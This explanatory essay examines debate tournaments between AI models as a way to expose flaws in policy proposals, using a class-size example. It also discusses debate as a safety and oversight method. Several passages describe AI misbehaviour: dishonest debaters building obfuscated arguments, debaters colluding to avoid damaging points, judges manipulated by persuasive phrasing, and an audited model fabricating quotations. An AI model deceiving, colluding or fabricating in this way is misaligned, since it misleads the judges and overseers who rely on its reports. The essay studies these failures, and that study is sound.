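# Debate tournaments between AI models as a way to find errors in policy proposals

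## What a policy debate between AI models is meant to do

A debate tournament between AI models tests policy proposals by having language models argue over them. An organiser writes a motion, the policy statement that one side defends and the other attacks, and assigns a model, called a debater, to each side. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides which side won. The organiser repeats this with other pairings and motions and combines the results. The hope is that an opponent will point out errors and omissions that a model working alone would not mention.

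A legislator considering the motion "This state should cut class sizes in kindergarten through third grade from 30 pupils to 20" could ask a single model for a memo. The model might write that smaller classes give each child more of the teacher's time, and that young pupils learned more in small classes in Project STAR, a large experiment in Tennessee. It might add that the policy costs a lot but parents like it, and conclude that the state should go ahead. This reasoning is sensible, and it is close to the case for a law that California passed in 1996, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. California's experience suggests what such a memo can miss.

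### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot here means an error, an omitted consideration or an unexamined assumption that a model does not raise unprompted.

The most familiar kind of error is a false claim about facts or causes. The imagined memo assumes that the Tennessee gains will carry over to a whole state at once. That assumption could be false even if the Tennessee evidence is sound. WestEd, an American education research agency, lists the conditions behind the Tennessee result, including enough classrooms and enough good teachers. Every STAR teacher held a state certificate, whereas California had to hire in a hurry. Education Week (1999) reported the interim findings of an evaluation that the legislature had ordered. The number of teachers in the affected grades rose by 38 percent between 1996 and 1998, while their average education, experience and credentials fell sharply.

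A memo can also leave out some of the people a policy affects, even if every sentence in it is correct. *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2002) pointed out that hiring thousands of new teachers could offset the benefit of smaller classes, above all in poor communities whose schools already struggled to find staff. In South Central Los Angeles, experienced teachers left for new posts in richer areas, and beginners without certificates took many of the vacancies. But a memo that condemned the policy on the teacher shortage alone would also be incomplete. A later economics paper, described by the education news site K-12 Dive, found that California's smaller classes also drew pupils back from private schools.

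Framing is harder to catch, because every sentence can be true and every fact about the listed options can be present. The motion offers a choice between classes of 20 and classes of 30, which does not prompt anyone to ask whether $1 billion a year would do more if spent on tutoring, on higher pay for teachers who stay in poor schools, or on small classes only where pupils are furthest behind. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) gives a historical example. In 1941 both the United States and Japan calculated, correctly, that the American oil embargo would exhaust Japan's reserves within six months. American officials saw the embargo as a way to bring Japan to the negotiating table, but the Japanese government saw it as a loss to avoid and was more willing to gamble on war. When a question is too narrow, the handbook recommends an exercise in which a team rephrases the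 problem, asks a series of "why" and "how" questions about it, widens it, breaks it into parts and finally reverses it.

A debate is unlikely to be equally good at all three. An attacker has an obvious motive to look for false claims, and a fairly strong one to bring up the children the memo left out. But both debaters are given the wording of the motion. Unless the rules let the attacker propose a different policy, they may argue skillfully about 20 against 30 and never question the framing.

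### Red teams and devil's advocates

Red teaming, which long predates language models, means assigning someone to attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses before they do harm. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it more broadly, as the independent use of structured critical thinking to help someone reach a better-informed decision. Its list of uses includes challenging assumptions, finding flaws in logic and identifying other options. The US Army's handbook, quoted in The Forge's *Forgotten ADF Red Teaming and Alternative Analysis*, adds the hope of finding alternatives "we might not have known existed", which concerns how a problem is framed as well as errors in the plan. Civilian policymakers have also borrowed the practice. The Ministry of Defence now shares its methods of challenge with other departments, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a British government blog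 post.

The British handbook also distinguishes a red team, which examines the plan, from a red cell, which adopts the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary or an important stakeholder. People often confuse the two. An AI debater told to attack a motion does some of both, and playing a part may interfere with its examination of the plan.

US intelligence officers ran into this trouble when they tried to copy the devil's advocate, an office Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century to collect every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes the attempt. On 4 October 1973, the intelligence community's watch report called major Arab-Israeli hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". War broke out two days later. William Colby, the new director of central intelligence,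 wrote to Henry Kissinger that the failure lay less in missing facts than in interpretation, and that analysis needed an automatic challenge to the consensus. One of his deputies suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, in a clearly labelled annex, to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year.

Colby's staff then interviewed the managers who would have to work with such a system. The proposal came from a worry that agencies were not airing minority views and that important contingencies might not get full attention. But most of the managers disliked the proposal. Some said the advocate's role pushes a person towards ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. Another asked what a policymaker can do with the advocate's case, other than worry about it, when the analysts have no grounds for thinking it correct. The initiative ended without a decision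 to set anything up, although Marchio credits its lessons with helping to bring about later efforts such as the Red Cell, created after the attacks of September 2001.

Both objections apply almost unchanged to AI debaters. One is that an assigned opponent may do worse than a sincere one. Psychologists have tested this on people, and it needs testing on models too. The other is about how much each argument matters, since a legislator can do little with twenty arguments against smaller classes without knowing which two are important.

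There is little evidence on how well institutional dissent works among humans. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the intelligence community had made little effort to assess whether its structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy, improved its analysis. The British handbook argues that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis before the 2003 Iraq war, which is plausible but is an argument from hindsight. The human record gives a reason to try adversarial review and shows ways it goes wrong, but it provides no success rate that could be applied to AI models.

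### Two lines of AI research

The best-known proposal for debate between AI models came from researchers at OpenAI who wanted to train systems whose answers people could not check directly, rather than to find errors in policy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". OpenAI's announcement of the paper (2018) compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses, because jurors know less than either expert but may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

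"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, and seems to have won because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the traveller had not considered. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them cannot think of another statement that would change the judge's mind.

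This example shows how an opponent can bring up a hidden problem, and also why the original design is not quite a tool for reviewing policy. As Irving and colleagues say, the debate does not list all the relevant considerations; Bali's beaches, for example, never come up. Good play selects a single line of argument, and the exchange can be short because it ignores the rest. That suits a judge who needs one answer, but a legislator reviewing the class-size motion may want the other lines of argument too. Irving and colleagues also raise a related doubt, that many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence together while a debate explores only one.

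In the 2018 game, both agents may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a position it thinks is wrong. A policy tournament assigns the sides, so one debater may have to argue the weaker case. The theoretical incentive for ideal players to tell the truth therefore does not automatically apply to the tournament.

The paper's only completed experiment used no language. The judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent of the time when two programs took turns choosing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. This was a fair demonstration of the mechanism, but it used digits with known labels, which policies don't have.

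The other line of research is called multi-agent debate. Several model instances answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this, usually with three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds. The group scored 82 percent on arithmetic problems, compared with 67 percent for a single copy, and 85 percent on grade-school maths, compared with 77 percent. In some cases the group reached the right answer even though every copy began with a wrong one, so the procedure did more than spread an answer that one copy already had.

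The word "debate" refers to rather different things here. Du and colleagues did not assign sides to the copies of a model, and wanted them to reach a single shared answer. They described the models as relatively "agreeable", and found that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Agreement is a reasonable goal for a maths problem, which has one right answer. But when several copies of a model agree on a class-size policy, that may only mean they dropped an objection along the way.

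In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that multi-agent debate still has no widely accepted definition. Some versions require consensus, and some have a judge. Researchers most often test debate on general-knowledge questions, and a large share of the work concerns mathematics. A claim that debate between models "works" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which procedure was used and on what kind of question.

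### Ranking debaters, finding answers, testing proposals

Much of the confusion about AI debate comes from mixing up three purposes: ranking the debaters, reaching a correct answer, and testing a proposal.

*This House Debates AI* ranked one model, Llama 3.1 405B, alongside 20 experienced human debaters over 100 debates, each rated by five people. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and came sixth out of 21. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but only level with them on most points of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters' opinions also tended to move towards whichever side they had picked as the winner. Even a carefully computed table of wins therefore mixes substance with polish. It shows who argues well but doesn't count the flaws that anyone found in the motions.

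Research on correct answers measures whether debate makes the judge right more often. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for example, human debaters argued over questions about a story that the judge could not read. They quoted passages as evidence, and the judge could question them. Training models to win debates can also make judges more accurate, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found on reading questions. But somebody already knew the answers to the questions in these studies. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, told Quanta Magazine for *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers and that many real questions don't.

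Testing a proposal is a different job again, because it should produce a list of faults rather than a verdict. Suppose the attacker in the class-size debate raises the teacher shortage but argues everything else badly and loses. The debate has still succeeded as a test, provided that someone reads the transcript and not only the result. Now suppose the judge correctly concludes that the state should adopt the policy, but neither debater has mentioned the schools that will lose their best teachers. The legislature then passes a law with a defect that it could have repaired by, say, paying those teachers to stay. A strong enough debater might also win with a bad motion against a weak opponent, which would raise the debater's rank and hide the flaw.

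A tournament's ability to find blind spots in policy is better measured by counting the genuine, important faults that the debate brought out and a simpler method did not. A high win rate or an accurate judge is not enough to show this ability, because each is evidence about only part of the tournament.

### What a tournament has to beat

Debate needs to be compared with simpler methods, because almost any second look at a memo will find something. In a consultancy, the judge hears one adviser defend one answer, with no opponent. This is roughly the legislator's position when she questions the model that wrote the memo. A majority vote takes the most common answer among independent responses, from one model or several, with no discussion. Du and colleagues found that three copies voting scored 69 percent on arithmetic, barely above a single copy, but 81 percent on grade-school maths, halfway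 between a single copy and debate. Voting helps less with omissions, because a consideration that only one response in five mentions will be outvoted. A critic is a model that looks for faults in a given answer without having to win a debate. It is quite possible that a critic briefly instructed to list what the class-size memo leaves out would find the teacher shortage as readily as a debater would, and for less money.

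A test of these debates should establish whether opposing models find errors in a policy proposal that a single model misses, even when that model has had the same chance to check its own work.

The choice of opponents also matters. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a base or training lineage. If two debaters from one family have learned the same habit of treating class size as a yes-or-no question, a debate between them will not expose it. Using models from different developers may not solve this, because they may have learned from much the same text. Do different models miss the same errors, or does each catch some that the others overlook?

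The debaters or the judge could also corrupt the contest. A debater might win by sounding confident, or a judge might favour whichever argument resembles its own prior opinion. Two debaters might also come to avoid the most damaging point, with or without an explicit signal, while appearing to argue fiercely. In each case the legislator would receive a motion that seemed to have survived attack, and she might trust it more than the original memo.

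## How a tournament is run and scored

Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark is a public ranking of language models by how well they argue. Two models debate a motion for ten turns, then swap sides and debate it again. Three other models judge each debate, and where feasible, Mazur picks them from different model families than the debaters. The June 2026 snapshot covered 3,138 rated debates.

A legislator's staff could use most of this procedure to examine the class-size motion, but some choices that make a ranking fairer also make a policy review less useful.

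### Before the first turn

The wording of the motion determines what each side can argue. The class-size motion, for example, gives no date. A defender under pressure about the teacher shortage can reply that the state would phase the change in over six years, and the judge has no way to decide whether that is still the same policy. Adding "by next September" rules out that reply but makes the attacker's job much easier. A softer verb helps the defender, since almost nobody could lose while defending the claim that a state "should consider" smaller classes. If the staff also want the framing examined, they can add a rule letting the attacker propose another use for the same money.

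Next, the organizers choose the models. A ranking such as Mazur's helps them find capable debaters, but for finding errors in a proposal, it probably matters more whether the models notice different things.

The organiser then assigns the sides, regardless of the models' own views. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), each model argued both stances, and the researchers also calculated separate ratings for debates in which a model argued for its initial opinion and those in which it argued against it. This is sensible because a model may argue less well for a side it would not choose.

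The organiser also decides whether debaters argue from memory, from a shared file of documents, or from web searches. Memory is a problem in historical cases because any current model has probably read about California's teacher shortage. If it finds that flaw in a memo about the 1996 law, it may only be remembering what happened. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy-deliberation system that addresses this problem in two ways. When it replays a past policy debate, it restricts web searches to dates before that debate ended. Another mode changes the original scenario and checks whether the system's proposals change with it. For the class-size memo, that might mean inventing a state with plenty of teachers and no spare classrooms, and checking whether the debaters still warn of a teacher shortage.

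### Turns and pairings

If the debaters alternate, each side speaks five times in ten turns. On the class-size motion, the attacker might open by arguing that the state cannot find enough trained teachers. The defender answers that it can if it spreads the change over six years. The attacker replies that the training colleges could not fill the posts in six years either. The legislator has now learned that the policy depends on how many teachers the colleges can train, which she might not have learned from a single list of objections. Later turns could establish that number, or the debaters could repeat themselves.

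Length limits make it harder to find errors in a proposal. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) limited each argument to 150 words and a whole transcript to 600, to stop model judges from rewarding whoever wrote more. The limit is reasonable for comparing debaters, but 150 words have room for perhaps two objections with evidence. A policy review would do better to let the attacker list every objection first and apply the word limit only to the exchange that follows.

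Tournaments can also balance the order in which debaters speak. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used two formats. When the debaters took turns, the researchers alternated who opened. When both wrote at once, the researchers could show the judge the same pair of arguments in both orders and average the outcomes. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* ran every match four times, so that each debater argued each side once as first speaker and once as second.

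The pairing rule affects how many debates a tournament needs, and therefore its cost. In a round-robin, every debater meets every other, so 16 debaters make 120 pairings, or 480 debates if each pairing needs four. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* instead used a Swiss system, common in chess tournaments, in which each debater meets the closest-ranked opponent it has not yet faced. Sixteen debaters then need only four rounds of eight pairings, or 128 debates at four per pairing. Close matches help rank the debaters, but they may not be the best way to find faults in a motion. A legislator with one motion and a small budget might prefer a few pairings between models that tend to raise different objections.

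### Judges

Early automated tournaments used a single judge. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) had models debate a fixed set of topics and gave each transcript to one language model to score. The rankings broadly matched those of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. This agreement is good evidence that the method could pick out generally capable models, but weak evidence about the quality of any particular verdict.

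With a panel, organizers can see how much a verdict depends on who is judging. Mazur reports agreement between judges of about 0.58 when ties count and about 0.85 on clear wins, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Judges reading the same transcript differ fairly often, but much of the difference seems to be about whether a side did enough to win, and they disagree less often about which side was ahead. High agreement does not make a verdict correct, since three judges may share a mistaken opinion about class sizes.

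The organiser can also ask judges to do more than pick a winner. In *This House Debates AI*, raters scored each debate from 0 to 100 on eleven qualities, with separate scores for evidence and clarity. For a policy review, it would be more useful for the judge to list each objection, mark whether the defender answered it, and say how much it matters.

### From verdicts to ratings

To combine verdicts across pairings, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests from 1952. It gives each debater a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the model predicts that

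P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A debater with three times its opponent's strength should win three out of four debates. A computer searches for the strengths that make the whole set of results most likely.

Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which analyses about 1.8 million head-to-head comparisons of chat models, defines a rating as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. If A's rating is *D* points higher than B's, the formula becomes

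P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64 percent of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64), counting a tie as half a win. With a gap of 400 points, it should win about 91 percent of the time.

A reader can't do this calculation for a debate leaderboard that publishes ratings without the formula, because the meaning of a gap depends on the scale. Arena, which runs the ranking once called Chatbot Arena, describes multiplying its coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000 as a "purely cosmetic transformation". Adding 1,000 to every rating doesn't change the gaps. But Arena writes its model with the sigmoid function, which conventionally uses powers of *e* (about 2.72), while the Elo formula uses powers of 10. If someone multiplied coefficients from the sigmoid version by 400, a 100-point gap would correspond to a win probability of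 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.25)), or only 56 percent.

Elo adjusts two players' ratings after every match, so the same results in a different order can produce different ratings. For this reason, *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reported Bradley-Terry strengths alongside Elo ratings. Bradley-Terry uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't affect the estimated strengths.

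Neither method can make up for too few debates. Suppose A wins 24 of 40 debates against B, which is 60 percent and corresponds to a rating gap of about 70 points. The usual margin of error puts A's win rate between roughly 45 and 75 percent, so A could be anywhere from 35 points behind B to 190 ahead.

### What a side swap removes

Some motions are easier to attack than to defend. Suppose that on the class-size motion, the attacker wins 70 percent of debates between equally good debaters. If debater X always attacks and debater Y always defends, X wins 14 debates out of 20 and looks much stronger. The organiser then runs 20 more with the sides reversed. The invented results below show what happens if X and Y are equally good, and what happens if X is better.

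| | X wins when attacking | X wins when defending | X wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y equally good | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| X better than Y | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 40 |

In the first row, the advantage of attacking cancels out, so the score is even. In the second, X still leads, but by less than you would expect from its 16 wins as attacker.

If the attacker wins 19 times in 20 whichever model takes that role, two models that debate twice, swapping sides, will nearly always win once each, and the organiser will learn almost nothing about them. Swapping sides also does not remove an advantage from speaking last unless the organiser varies the speaking order.

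A bigger drawback for policy review is that side swaps cancel out the advantage of arguing one side, which may be just what the legislator wants to know about. If attackers beat defenders 70 percent of the time across many pairs of models, then either the motion has a serious weakness or the judges were already biased against it. Both possibilities are worth investigating, but they don't show up in a table of debater ratings. An organiser who runs side swaps should therefore publish the results by side as well as the combined ratings.

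### Why a rating cannot count errors

Bradley-Terry ratings depend only on the differences between debaters. If every model in the tournament became twice as good at finding flaws, and the judges still gave each model the same share of wins against each opponent, the ratings would not change.

The same property completely hides shared blind spots. Suppose no debater mentions that experienced teachers will leave poor schools for new posts in rich ones. No debater loses for the omission, because its opponent made it too, so the ratings are the same as if the problem did not exist. No amount of extra data of the same kind would turn the LLM Debate Benchmark's ranking into a measure of what the debates missed, though this is not a defect in a ranking of debaters.

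### Planting flaws and counting them

To count the errors a tournament finds, an organiser needs a document whose errors she already knows. The simplest way to get one is to take a memo that policy experts consider sound and plant flaws in it. She then gives copies to the tournament and to cheaper alternatives, such as a single critic, and counts the flaws each one finds. Researchers have done this with scientific papers and financial documents. They tested models as reviewers, without debates or policy memos, but most of the method carries over.

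In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, so to make the test harder he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. For example, he removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that the researchers might have left some out.

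This matters for policy because the dangerous flaw is often an omission. The organiser can also plant a framing flaw by deleting text. For example, if the original class-size memo compares smaller classes with tutoring at the same cost, the organiser can remove the comparison and see whether the omission comes up in the debate.

Planted flaws need checking, because many are trivial or not wrong at all. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, had one model write errors into papers from eight fields and a second model remove those that looked like typos or did not harm the argument. The researchers examined 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors, and five ambiguous. *FLAWS* (2025), a similar test, also filtered out errors that were too easy to spot. Among papers outside machine learning, it kept only 7 percent of the errors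 GPT-5 had inserted and 32 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For financial documents, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) had five experts verify the errors and limited the number in each document to keep it realistic.

If models write the planted flaws, they may write the kinds that models notice. Nguyen and colleagues raise this worry about their own test, on which the best system caught 71.6 percent of errors. They also compared AI and human reviews of real papers. People had written 39 percent of all the comments but 80 percent of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether it was novel. The nearest equivalent in a policy memo is a comment on the framing, so people who know the policy area should write at least some of the planted flaws.

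The organiser then has to decide whether a debater has found a flaw. Nguyen and colleagues required the reviewer to quote the altered passage, and then had a model judge whether the explanation identified the same error. This works for false claims but not for omissions, because a deleted paragraph leaves nothing to quote. For omissions, the organiser should write down beforehand what a correct finding has to mention, so that "The memo ignores practical difficulties" doesn't count as finding that the memo omits the teacher shortage.

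False alarms are harder to count, and neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured them properly. This matters because a reviewer that objects to everything can score well on a test that counts only planted flaws. In Litvak's test, the system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments. Without extended reasoning, the same model made 704 comments and caught 66 errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, though some may have been, because the papers surely had faults besides the planted ones.

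In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted corruptions in 48 papers, eight papers at a time. It found 4 of the 144 corruptions. It also raised false alarms, reporting absurd phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers and supplying page numbers for them. The model had to fetch the papers from web links, so it may have failed to open them, and one run of one free-tier model is weak evidence about others. A simple program can catch this kind of fabrication in a debate by checking that every quotation appears in the memo. An expert has to judge the remaining objections that don't match a planted error. When the model in the same study checked a single paper with three planted corruptions, it missed all three and reported six other faults, and Parekh and colleagues could not tell whether these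 were invented or real.

The last part of the score is cost. Litvak's leading general models cost about four cents for each error they caught, while Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, cost $8.77. That average is a little unfair to Refine.ink, which caught the most errors that no other system found. A fairer measure is the cost of each additional flaw found. The invented figures below compare two ways of reviewing a class-size memo with ten planted flaws, after experts have checked every objection that doesn't match a planted flaw.

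| | Planted flaws found | Other real flaws found | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 5 of 10 | 2 | 4 | $0.50 |
| Debate with side swap | 7 of 10 | 4 | 16 | $6.50 |

The debate found four more real flaws than the critic for an extra $6, or $1.50 each. It also produced twelve more false alarms. If a staff member takes half an hour to dismiss each one, those six hours cost far more than the models did. Whether the debate was worth it depends on how important the four extra flaws were, so the experts should rate the importance of each planted flaw before the test.

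### KITA AI

Some designs don't pick a winner. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues built KITA AI, for example, to show policymakers who disagrees about a policy and why. One part creates a set of stakeholders, each with a demographic identity and a set of values, and a second runs the debate between them. A third writes reports on the outcome under several value systems, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

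Under the debate's formal rules, an objection must quote the argument it targets, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The system records the arguments as a graph, a diagram with an arrow from each objection to its target, and uses it to work out which proposals survive. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues take this last step from a 1995 theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Its basic idea is that an argument stands if every argument attacking it is defeated by one that itself stands.

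The exchange about teachers is a small example. Argument A is that the state should cut class sizes to 20. Argument B, that the state cannot find enough trained teachers, attacks A. Argument C, that the state can find them over six years, attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands and defeats B. B was the only attack on A, so A also stands and the proposal survives. If the defender had not offered C, B would have defeated A and the proposal would have failed.

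If the attacker replies that the colleges could not train enough teachers in six years either, B and C attack each other. One consistent position accepts A and C, another accepts B alone, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them. A tournament judge would have to pick a winner or call a tie. KITA AI instead aims to report lasting disagreement as a finding, which seems more useful to the legislator. She would learn that the decision depends on how fast the colleges can train teachers, which she can then investigate.

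The concession rule encourages complete replies, but it counts every unanswered objection as accepted. A defender with eight objections to answer and room for three replies will concede five, including some weak ones. An attacker could exploit this by raising many trivial points. The graph also omits any objection that nobody raised. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that later stages cannot recover a stakeholder missing from the start. They also caution that the stakeholders carry the biases of the underlying models and that using them does not amount to consulting real people. They describe the system and its uses, but do not report how many real policy flaws it finds.

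### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different arrangement in a 2026 blog post, *LLM-judged policy debates*. He thinks that conventional wisdom about many policies conflicts with details that experts know, and that people dismiss experts who point this out as politically biased. In his view, language models have learned most of these details too, but they repeat the conventional wisdom when asked a simple question and do not identify the conflict until someone points it out. The judge therefore has something very close to a blind spot.

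Hanson's draft therefore tests the judge's opinion. Two debaters and a model judge each begin by publishing a short position, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. The debaters then submit analyses of up to about 2,000 words that cite expert sources, and the judge responds with its own analysis and a new position. After three such rounds, the judge's last position is the verdict. Hanson expects three rounds to be enough to force the judge to face the conflicts, since the debaters can point it to standard results. He also suggests that everyone might agree beforehand on a framework, such as economic efficiency, to avoid arguing about values each time. That would save effort, but no one could then challenge that part of the framing.

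The draft records what changed the judge's mind. If the judge's support for smaller classes drops from 75 to 40 after an analysis of teacher hiring, the legislator knows which argument to examine. Mazur's win-or-lose verdicts do not include such a record.

Hanson's commenters were less sure. One thought models were so easy to manipulate that the contest would become a hunt for "magic phrases". Another disputed that models escape accusations of bias, writing that people on all sides already accuse them of it and that nobody can refute the charge because observers cannot trace how a model reached its verdict. A third predicted that whoever went last would have a major advantage, because models tend to agree with the latest thing they read. The draft partly guards against that by giving both debaters the same deadline in each round, but a debater would still gain something by waiting to read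 the other's analysis before submitting.

The manipulation objection is the most serious because Hanson's design treats movement away from conventional wisdom as a sign that the process is working, and a judge that is swayed by any confident, expert-sounding text would also move away from it. An organiser could test for this by having one debater cite a few invented results and checking whether the judge's score shifts as much as it does for real ones.

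## What theory predicts about when debate exposes errors

A person who cannot verify a long argument can often verify one small piece of it. Irving and colleagues designed their 2018 debate game around this. Two opponents argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step, and the judge checks that step.

Suppose the class-size memo puts the cost of the plan at $1 billion a year across 1,024 school districts, and the true figure is higher. The legislator doesn't have time to audit them all. When the attacker says the total is wrong, the defender has to give a subtotal for each half of the districts, and the two must add up to $1 billion. At least one subtotal is then false. The attacker picks a false one, and the defender splits that half again. After ten splits a single district remains, so the legislator only has to check ten simple sums and audit that district's accounts.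 Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, where the judge only has to check whether one number is prime at the end.

A defender that gives the true total is safe, because every subtotal is also true and the attacker has no error to point out. Honesty is therefore the winning strategy, provided that the attacker wants to expose lies. The attacker has that motive because the game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. The argument fails if the debaters have a reason not to expose each other's lies.

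The same idea works in Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but she can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score. Whether the move was good depends on a huge tree of possible continuations, and the one path that strong opponents choose is evidence about the rest. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge has to inspect very little of a debate transcript, even for complex tasks.

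### One adviser, two opponents

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which problems the judge can decide with different kinds of help.

| Help the judge receives | Problems she can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Do these subtotals add up? |
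| One adviser that can show its evidence | NP | Does a school timetable without clashes exist? |
| Two debaters and a polynomial number of turns | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in Go with a turn limit? |

A timetable may be hard to find, but once the adviser produces one, anybody can check it for clashes. Problems of this kind make up NP. It is harder to write a proof that a player can force a win in a game, because the proof has to cover every reply the opponent might make. A debate avoids going through them all by letting the opponent choose its best reply. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

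The result assumes that the debaters play optimally, which requires unlimited computing power, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the result shows only that a winning strategy exists, not that a model can learn it.

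### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the budget example, the attacker could tell which half of the districts had the false subtotal. In a real dispute, the attacker may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but not know where the argument fails.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report trying debate with human debaters and judges, on physics questions among others. A dishonest debater could often build a case with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number that quick tests show is not prime but whose factors nobody has published. A debater that wants to deny it has any prime factors can choose a number X and claim that there are none below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an honest opponent would have to factor the number to know which.

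Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust that trick. They also describe a more worrying method that uses ordinary arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process many times. By then, either the claim it is defending happens to be true, or it has accumulated many false claims that it is allowed to assume.

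A class-size memo might forecast higher test scores through 100 steps about matters such as hiring, staff turnover and building work, one of which is wrong. The attacker doubts the forecast because similar ones have failed elsewhere, but it can only challenge a step at random, and the judge will find that step sound 99 times in 100. An honest memo with 100 correct steps looks almost the same to her. An attacker could also plausibly tell her that the honest memo must contain a mistake somewhere, because if each of 100 independent steps is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent.

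Shorter arguments would help, but they are not always available. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning can be short while the version a human could check is far too long to write out. The debaters can then explore only part of that version, so an obfuscated argument can succeed.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate in which one debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a human judges the last one directly. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns points in proportion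 to the estimator's error. It can also earn points in earlier rounds by catching the estimator in an inconsistency, such as rating a claim as doubtful and then rating everything that supports it as nearly certain.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. To score well, the prover must find a subclaim where that estimate is badly wrong. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. A flaw that nobody can find therefore helps the estimator, whereas under the 2018 rules it helped the dishonest debater.

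Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort, as long as each round has only a few subclaims. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. (The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition.) Their example of a stable argument is that a drug works because two-thirds of the studies found that it does. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The 100-step forecast is unstable because one bad step ruins it. A prover with a sound but unstable argument loses because the protocol can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one.

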